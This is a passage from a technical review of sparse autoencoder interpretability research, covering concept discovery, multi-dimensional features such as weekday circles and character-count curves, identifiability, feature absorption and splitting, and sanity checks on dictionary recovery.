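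On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had scored in AxBench, but still below prompting. Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the simple tags than with the automatic descriptions. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept itself. Human labels made it possible to find latents that the automatic descriptions had missed or misnamed.

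Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, also reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes. Its interpretability team then announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

### Discovering concepts versus detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept such as "basketball player" and needs a direction for it, which is the task labelled methods are designed for. The paper argues that a dictionary's advantage is that it supplies a list of candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't know which one to look for.

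They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer to a particular question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

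In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the latents confirmed it. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but would have needed a reason to look for that word at the end of the first line.

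Latents can also be useful for discovery even when they make too many errors to serve as detectors. Once researchers have used a latent to form the hypothesis that surprise matters, they can label headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The hypothesis may still be right even if the latent misses half of the surprising headlines. If the latent's description is wrong, researchers will probably find out from the new labels.

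A simpler method might have made the same discovery, which weakens this reply. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find two flaws in their datasets that nobody had listed. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent that responded to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a period more often. But when they went back to ordinary logistic regression, its most confident mistakes and strongest activations revealed the same flaws.

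They had hindsight by then, and a classifier gives one direction, while an SAE can offer many candidates. The headline study is better evidence because it compared methods before anyone knew the answers. But it used an SAE to learn about headlines, and it could succeed whether or not the latents match units that the underlying network uses. The rhyming study provides evidence about the network because the researchers intervened on it.

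Both studies needed labels or interventions to confirm the hypotheses drawn from the dictionary. The headline study also needed engagement figures to choose among the latents.

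## Concepts that need a subspace or a curve

The case for finding concepts without labels starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers hold in a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that many concepts each have their own direction, and that one number, the position along that direction, gives the concept's strength. Successful probes support this claim. The strong claim is that all concepts are represented this way, so a single clear exception would refute it.

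### When two dimensions are one concept

Suppose a layer places the days of the week evenly around a circle. If we number the days from Monday = 0, day α has the coordinates

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

For Monday this gives (cos 0, sin 0) = (1, 0). For Tuesday, one seventh of a turn further on, it gives (0.62, 0.78).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
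| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the first axis. The second axis gives seven different values, but in the wrong order, with Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. One direction with a cutoff can still detect any single day. For example, only Monday has a value above about 0.62 along (1, 0). But a single direction doesn't preserve how the days relate to one another. In the plane, moving one day later is always the same turn of about 51 degrees. Along the second axis, it raises the value by 0.78 when starting from Monday and lowers it by 0.54 when starting from Wednesday.

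Two numbers can also be two separate concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional concept reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its numbers into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

1. The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
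2. The inputs fall into separate groups, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own axis.

A concept that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible, so its dimensions belong together.

The weekday circle doesn't meet the first condition, because a first coordinate of 1 guarantees a second coordinate of 0. Seven isolated points do meet the second condition, and so are strictly reducible, because a line through any two of them puts two days in one dimension and leaves the other five outside it. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores. One measures how much the two coordinates reveal about each other, at the rotation where they reveal least. The other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An unbroken circle would score lower on this second measure than seven points, and so look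 less reducible, so the result depends partly on whether the network puts anything between the days.

### Finding the circles and moving points on them

Engels and colleagues found circles in language models by grouping the atoms of sparse autoencoders, without using day labels. The sparsity penalty explains why this can work. With atoms along the two axes, the coefficients for Tuesday add up to 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40, but with an atom pointing at Tuesday, a single coefficient of 1 is enough. Training should therefore produce several atoms in the same plane, with high cosine similarities between neighbors.

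The researchers grouped similar atoms, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, they had already spotted circles by eye for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by score. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. The researchers don't know why they found so few other multi-dimensional concepts they could interpret.

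They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. They moved the activation vector at the starting day's word to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this pushed the model toward the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did.

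Most of these experiments used labels to locate the circle, but the plane found without labels, from the grouped atoms, also worked. The measure was the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, it averaged −2.58 with the labelled circle and −2.01 with the unlabelled plane. When the researchers reused both on layer 6 without refitting, the labelled circle gave 0.03 and the unlabelled plane gave −2.32. They still needed labels to mark where each day sits in the plane.

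GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. Even a model that calculates well may do so without using the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite work by Feucht and others in which Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. Moving a point on the circle would change the answer even then, because it changes which day the calculation starts from.

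### Seven points or a ring?

Engels and colleagues also found that adding "very early" to "Monday" moves its vector toward Sunday, and adding "very late" moves it toward Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. Times moved the vectors around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as the times did. Nearly all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

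To see which part of the vector affected the prediction, they used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the early-late direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Vectors from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context adds equally to all the days.

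The days therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than points on a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as color.

### Circles from correlated words

A circle can also appear when a layer stores ordinary one-dimensional concepts that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues traced the circle of months in their small networks to the text, where "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". PCA on the word lists alone arranges the months in a circle, and the networks reproduced this arrangement when they had few dimensions available.

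A linear readout recovered the separate months from the researchers' network with an R² of 0.98, so the circle was a two-dimensional projection of directions that spanned more than two dimensions. As the researchers widened the layer, the months' directions became perpendicular to each other and the circle disappeared.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding, where the network records whether something such as "January" is there, from value-coding, where it records a quantity such as an angle or a map coordinate. They trained one network on addition that wraps around like a clock, and its representations formed circles even though the numbers in the data were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine values, which removed over 90% of the dimensions, and fell to 3% when they removed only those values.

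One can still defend the strong claim by calling the sine and the cosine two one-dimensional concepts. This works mathematically, but it doesn't fit a definition of concepts as properties that a person can name, because people have no words for the sine or cosine of a weekday's angle on the circle.

The circular arrangement of weekdays in language models is weak evidence alone for a two-dimensional concept, because correlations in text could produce it. The interventions are better evidence, but their results are also compatible with a separate state for each day.

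### Counting characters along a curve

A stronger exception to the strong claim comes from a quantity with many values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. Suppose lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the count from them.

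The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each number of characters in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages did not lie along a single direction.

They had first found the count through a dictionary with 10 million latents. Ten of its latents each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and about two were active at a time. Together, the atoms of these ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each atom.

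A latent can respond to a middle range of counts because the curve bends. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the counts lay along a straight line, a latent that was active at 45 would also be active at every higher count or every lower one. On a curve, a flat boundary can cut off a short arc, just as a cutoff of 0.8 along (1, 0) separates Monday from the other days. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a curve is a compromise, because 150 perpendicular directions would waste space and a single direction would make nearby counts too hard to distinguish.

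Interventions showed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the vector in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Attention heads estimate the space left on the line by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset.

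The dictionary found the count without labels but split it into ten pieces, each of which interacts separately with the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly avoids the fragmentation, but they could do so only because they knew which quantity to look for.

Another model may rely less on such a curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a model's character counts and got an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150. Removing the helix had little effect at familiar line widths but increased errors on wider lines.

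### Searching for subspaces directly

Some methods look for subspaces from the start. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats each concept in an image network as a subspace whose number of dimensions can vary. It uses the clustering method from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012), which first rebuilds each activation vector from as few of the other vectors as possible. For example, (3, 3, 0) is the sum of (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so the method links it to them, even if a vector from another concept lies closer. MCD then clusters the vectors by these links and runs PCA within each cluster to find the subspace's directions.

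The completeness of a set of concepts is the share of the last layer's class weights, w, that their subspaces cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the subspaces. If w is (2, 1, 2) and the concepts cover the first two axes, w⊥ is (0, 0, 2) and η is 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56.

For ten ImageNet classes in a version of ResNet50, reaching η = 0.5 took an average of 4.8 subspaces per class, compared with 146.7 single PCA directions. But the subspaces averaged 44.2 dimensions each, so together they used roughly 210 dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues recognize that one huge subspace would be complete but useless, so they also looked at how distinct the concepts were. On a photograph of a golden retriever, their method separated the head from the fur, while versions that forced concepts to be perpendicular did not. However, clustering doesn't test whether a subspace holds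 only one irreducible concept, and a 44-dimensional subspace could hold several.

With labels, a researcher can test whether a subspace contains a chosen concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use four measures:

- Retention is how accurately a probe reads the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a probe reads it from what remains after removing the subspace.
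- Purity is a probe's error rate for a second concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is its error rate for the second concept after the removal.

High retention and purity are good, as are low leakage and interference. The framework compares five ways of estimating the subspace. The table shows two of them, applied to BERT's representations of the gender and profession of people described in short biographies. Other researchers designed LEACE to erase concepts.

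| Concept | Estimator | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (guessing: 53.5%) | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Profession (guessing: 30.0%) | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% |

A probe can read the concept from either estimator's subspace, but removing the logistic regression subspace leaves most of the information behind. In the example of the four photographs with beards and neckties, removing the classifier's direction, (1, −1), leaves only the sum of the two neurons. That sum is 3 or 1 with a beard and 2 or 0 without one, so a cutoff still classifies three of the four photographs correctly. LEACE would also read beards with (1, −1), but it would remove the beard information along the writing direction, (1, 0). Neuron 1 would then vary only with neuron 2, which holds no information about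 beards.

A concept can have several subspaces with high retention, so the shape of one may not show how the network represents the concept. LEACE did best overall, but its guarantee of no leakage applies only to the data used to fit it.

Speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech network, was particularly hard to contain in a subspace. With 1,172 training speakers and 40 dimensions, LEACE retained 60.9% accuracy on new speakers and leaked 39.7%. With 500 dimensions, accuracy rose to 77.4% and leakage fell to 6.9%, but most of the speech sounds could then also be read from the subspace, with the error rate falling from 89.0% to 30.2%.

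### The shape each autoencoder assumes

An SAE can miss a concept whose shape doesn't fit the assumptions built into its encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out these assumptions from the region of activation space where each latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so such a boundary must be able to separate each concept from the others. For TopK, the regions depend mainly on angle, and using a fixed number of latents for every input amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

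They tested both assumptions on artificial clusters of points. In the first test, some clusters lay far from the origin and others lay closer to it, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. In the second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents.

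Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures an input's distances to learned landmarks instead of readings along directions. It squares these distances, multiplies them by a negative constant, and uses the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 as the code. Suppose the constant is −1 and three landmarks lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. An input at 1 has the code (0, 1, 0). The middle entry is zero for inputs at 0 and 3, whereas a ReLU latent on this line that is active at 1 must also be active at 0 or 3. An input at 2 is equally close to the second and third landmarks and has the code (0, 0.5, 0.5).

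SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster. On activations from DINOv2, SpaDE also had the latents that best matched single classes, with perfect scores for a few of the ten classes, such as "French horn" and "gas pump". However, the SAEs in this test had only 200 latents for a layer with 768 dimensions, and the study focused on concepts that exclude one another. SpaDE can also produce latents that are too specialized, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best choice for every network.

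### Groups, levels and regions

Other proposals keep the dictionary but change what counts as a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture a curve. A small group of atoms can span the subspace that contains the whole curve, or many atoms can each cover a short stretch, as the ten character-count atoms do. In both cases, the concept corresponds to a group of atoms. Engels and colleagues recovered the weekday plane by grouping atoms, and could not have seen it in any single atom.

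A hierarchical code would add a level above the atoms, such as a "character count" unit above the ten ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using hierarchical representations to simplify explanations when nobody knows how to describe the curve.

Fel and colleagues found patterns in DINOv2 that don't fit the idea of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions very well. Their 32,000 atoms were more similar to one another than random directions would be, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions to mark the two ends of one scale. The atoms most useful for outlining objects nearly all responded to borders and lay close to a low-dimensional subspace.

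Another proposal is that each activation vector is a sum of mixtures, each of which is a weighted average of landmark vectors. One mixture might place an image patch among animals, close to "rabbit", while others place it among colors and textures. The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to 1, so the possible mixtures fill a region with the landmarks at its corners. If "rabbit" is (4, 0) and "horse" is (0, 4), a mixture of three quarters rabbit and one quarter horse is (3, 1). If the only other mixture is a color mixture at (2, 1), the activation vector is (5, 2).

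This structure follows from how attention works, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The proposal still treats activation vectors as sums, but it limits how strong a concept can be. No patch can express "rabbit" more strongly than (4, 0), so a researcher who keeps adding the "rabbit" direction will eventually leave the region where real activations lie. Fel and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis, with preliminary evidence from one image network.

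## Whether the directions found are the network's own

A network may compute with units other than the atoms of a learned dictionary, even if people can name every atom. The case for finding concepts without labels depends on the assumptions that only a few concepts are active in any one input, and that minimizing reconstruction error with sparse codes recovers the directions of those concepts. Researchers have tested these assumptions through mathematical analysis, repeated training runs, and dictionaries or networks that contain random parts.

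### When the data allow only one answer

A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the activation vectors and the stated assumptions, ignoring the order and scale of its atoms. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data won't show which one is right.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of how this fails. Suppose a layer produces only two activation vectors, u and v, each for half of all inputs. Two quite different accounts fit:

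| Account | Concept | Share of inputs | Vector it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | c | 1/2 | Always u |
| First | d | 1/2 | Always v |
| Second | a | 3/4 | u two thirds of the time, v one third |
| Second | b | 1/4 | Always v |

In the second account, u appears in 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of inputs, as in the first. But the accounts differ on what v means. An input that produces v certainly has concept d in the first account, but is equally likely to have a or b in the second.

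Their framework describes any such account by how often each combination of concepts occurs and by how concepts turn into activation vectors, a process that may involve chance. A researcher makes assumptions about each part separately. The main theorem needs two further conditions. First, apart from noise, different combinations of concepts must produce different activation vectors. Second, all the accounts must share the same source of noise, and this noise must not hide differences between the accounts. The two accounts above break the second condition because only one involves chance. The three-color layer breaks the first if all colors may appear at once, because equal amounts of the three colors cancel out.

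When the conditions hold, any two accounts that fit the same activations can be translated into each other. The remaining ambiguity therefore consists of the translations that satisfy both the assumptions about how often concepts occur and those about how vectors arise. The dictionary is identifiable if these translations only reorder and rescale its entries.

Suppose two concepts have independent strengths that follow the same bell curve around zero, and the layer writes them along perpendicular directions. The activation vectors then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the directions cannot be identified from it. If each concept is usually absent, the cloud looks more like a cross with arms along the two directions, so they can be identified.

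These results describe what one could learn from unlimited data. They don't guarantee that training finds the answer, or that a real network satisfies the assumptions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a stronger result for sparse dictionaries. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M directions, no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out, and every set of K directions occurs together in sufficiently varied proportions. Then no other well-behaved dictionary of M directions can rebuild all the vectors using at most K directions each. Any dictionary that rebuilds the vectors exactly needs at least K directions for some inputs, and one with fewer than M directions in total sometimes needs at least 2K.

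The theorem doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than M atoms, and nobody knows M for a real network. It also requires that every set of concepts occurs, which is a strong assumption because one real concept often implies another. For example, every photograph of a dog is also a photograph of an animal.

### Two concepts for the price of one

Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). A photograph of a cat produces (1, 0), and one of a dog produces (1, 1). The correct dictionary has one atom for each concept. Another dictionary keeps the "animal" atom but replaces the "dog" atom with one along the sum of the two directions, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1.

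| Photograph | Activation vector | Codes with separate atoms | Codes with an atom for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dog | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every photograph perfectly. With the atom for the sum, a dog photograph needs one active latent instead of two, and its codes total 1.41 instead of 2. For 60 cats and 40 dogs, the sparsity penalty is 140λ with the correct dictionary and about 117λ with the other, so training favors the wrong one.

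The "animal" latent no longer activates for dogs. This is called absorption. A general latent stops activating on inputs where a more specific latent represents the general concept instead. All the photographs that activate the "animal" latent do show animals, so a researcher who looks only at its strongest examples would name it "animal" and miss that it doesn't activate for dogs.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a proof in which the specific atom includes a growing fraction δ of the general concept while the reconstruction stays perfect. With atoms of length 1, the codes for a dog add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A TopK autoencoder doesn't penalize this sum, but combining two concepts in one atom still frees a latent to represent something else.

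A team led by David Chanin found a real case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, in a study that Shi and colleagues summarize. One latent detected words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average for other letters, by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed this relative score by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent's atom, so this atom supplied the information about the letter S.

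Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. The researchers measured these rates only on first-letter spelling, and the rates depend on three cutoffs they chose by hand.

### Splitting and merging

Splitting divides one concept among several atoms. If "dog" and "cat" each have an atom that includes the "animal" direction, the dictionary may have no atom for animals in general. A split can reflect a real distinction in the network, but it can also occur without one.

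Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had only two clusters in 100 dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues' account, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents, unless the sparsity penalty was very large. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs for GPT-2 Small spread a single yes-or-no property, which of two names came first, over at least ten latents. Most of these latents responded to separate small groups of sentences with no apparent shared meaning.

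Some concepts have to be split across more than one dictionary latent because of their shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a single ReLU latent can exactly match a concept only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from everything else.

A dictionary with too few latents can have the opposite problem and merge correlated concepts into one atom, which researchers call hedging. Allowing too few active latents per input also causes merging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used SAEs allow too few. Allowing too many produced bad mixtures as well. The toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* sometimes merged correlated concepts themselves, so we need evidence about how the network being studied represents the concepts before we call a merged atom a mistake.

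### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to stop specific atoms from firing in place of general ones. Training minimizes the total error of several reconstructions of the activations. One uses only the first few latents, the next uses a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the animal example, suppose the smallest group contains only the "animal" latent. In the correct dictionary, this latent reconstructs each dog as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the latent does not activate for dogs, so the error is 2. With 40 dogs, absorption adds 40 to the loss and reduces the sparsity penalty by about 23λ. The correct dictionary therefore has the lower loss when λ is below about 1.7.

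SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every type except Matryoshka. At the larger size, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures, even though they were only average at reconstructing activations for a given level of sparsity. But their training imposes the nesting, so finding general and specific latents doesn't show that the network itself organizes concepts that way.

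### Do repeated runs agree?

An SAE starts from random weights, determined by a number called a seed. If dictionary learning recovers the network's own directions, changing the seed shouldn't change the atoms. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that runs with different seeds had only about 30% of their latents in common, a result cited by Chanin (2026) in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

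Other dictionaries have been much more stable. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94% of the atoms in one matched an atom in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These figures come from different dictionaries, so neither is a general rate.

Different runs may find the same subspaces even when they find different atoms. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and others, who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but many lay in subspaces that reappeared. We would expect this if the data determine a plane but not the axes within it, as when PCA found equal variation in every direction of the color layer. If so, researchers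 could trust the subspace without trusting any single atom in it.

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding all the latents that were unlike any in the smaller SAE reduced its squared reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. They then trained another SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those atoms, using about four of its own atoms for each one.

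Many atoms in the large dictionary may therefore be combinations, like the atom for "animal" plus "dog". A larger dictionary can both add missing concepts and combine existing ones, so its atoms aren't necessarily closer to basic units. However, applying the second SAE to the atoms doesn't test whether the network uses their components.

Archetypal SAEs, a proposed remedy for instability, require each atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which keeps the atoms within the region the data occupy. Repeated runs gave very similar dictionaries, but such agreement is evidence that the method recovered the network's own directions only if the runs could have produced different dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the agreement to the starting point. According to Shi and colleagues, the runs had all begun with the same atoms. When Brzozowski and Chung used independent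 starting points, the constraint did not make the runs agree any better.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argued in October 2026 that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying concepts, which they call atomic features. Their main result, the recovery principle, is that a dictionary too small for all the concepts should still recover the most common ones. With m atoms, it guarantees recovery of concept i if

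pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain concept i, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms, the four most common concepts appear in 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of inputs, and the frequencies of all the others add up to 5%. If C were 3, the guarantee would cover concepts that appear in at least 15% of inputs, so only the first two.

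The principle also requires the right level of sparsity, and for any two concepts, each must sometimes appear without the other. A separate version for hierarchies, such as animals and dogs, assumes that the specific concept can be stronger than the general one, which rules out perfect absorption. If "animal" has strength 1 and "dog" has strength 2, the activation vector is (1, 2). The absorbed dictionary would then need a negative amount of its "animal" atom, which its codes don't allow.

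The theory predicts that many atoms of a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data should share atoms, and that large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

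About 73% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent dictionary for the Gemini model, and 69% for the Nemotron model, had a match in every larger dictionary, again at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while PCA directions usually had almost no matches, and at most 15% of them matched.

The test of the third prediction used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level best. Some general concepts disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows, for each beginning, the share of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" was active.

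| Latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that the smallest dictionary has room for only one atom for the whole family, a medium one combines the general concept with each specific concept, and a large one has room to separate them. But the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too much sparsity rather than from dictionary size.

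These results are good evidence against the view that atoms only become narrower as dictionaries grow. They are weaker evidence that the atoms are the network's own units, because the study didn't test whether changing an atom changes what a network does. Repeated patterns in the texts could also produce stable atoms. The study used embedding vectors, which summarize whole texts, and Peng and colleagues list the residual streams of language models as a natural next test.

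The mathematical guarantee is also modest. If a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary with 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover on the order of 100 concepts. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share, so the true limit is probably higher.

### Recovery when the answer is known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known directions in artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct size, 3,200 latents, and the correct sparsity, a target of 20 active latents.

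When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its atoms. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other SAEs failed because of how they were designed or trained, and their reconstruction scores gave little indication of the failure. This test is harder than the one Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used in 2022, whose artificial data had only twice as many directions as dimensions.

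In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This fits the recovery principle and suggests that a dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts. The directions occurred independently, so the experiment didn't test the additional problems that correlated concepts cause.

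### Dictionaries for untrained networks

For a real language model, researchers can instead check whether a method gives equally good results when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights.

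The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in new passages. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, in line with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues. When they replaced each token's input with new random noise every time it appeared, scores fell close to chance.

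A random network can still pass along much of the structure of its input. If the word "serendipity" always enters as the same vector, a latent can respond to that word and be described accurately even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

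SAEs therefore find something different in a trained network, but the average description score may not show it. The chess experiment showed the difference more clearly because it compared latents with the known positions of pieces, rather than testing whether the latents had any simple description.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared a normal SAE with three restricted versions:

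- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the reading weights keep their random starting values.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token. Probing measures how well one latent, or five, can identify a labelled concept. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

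| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
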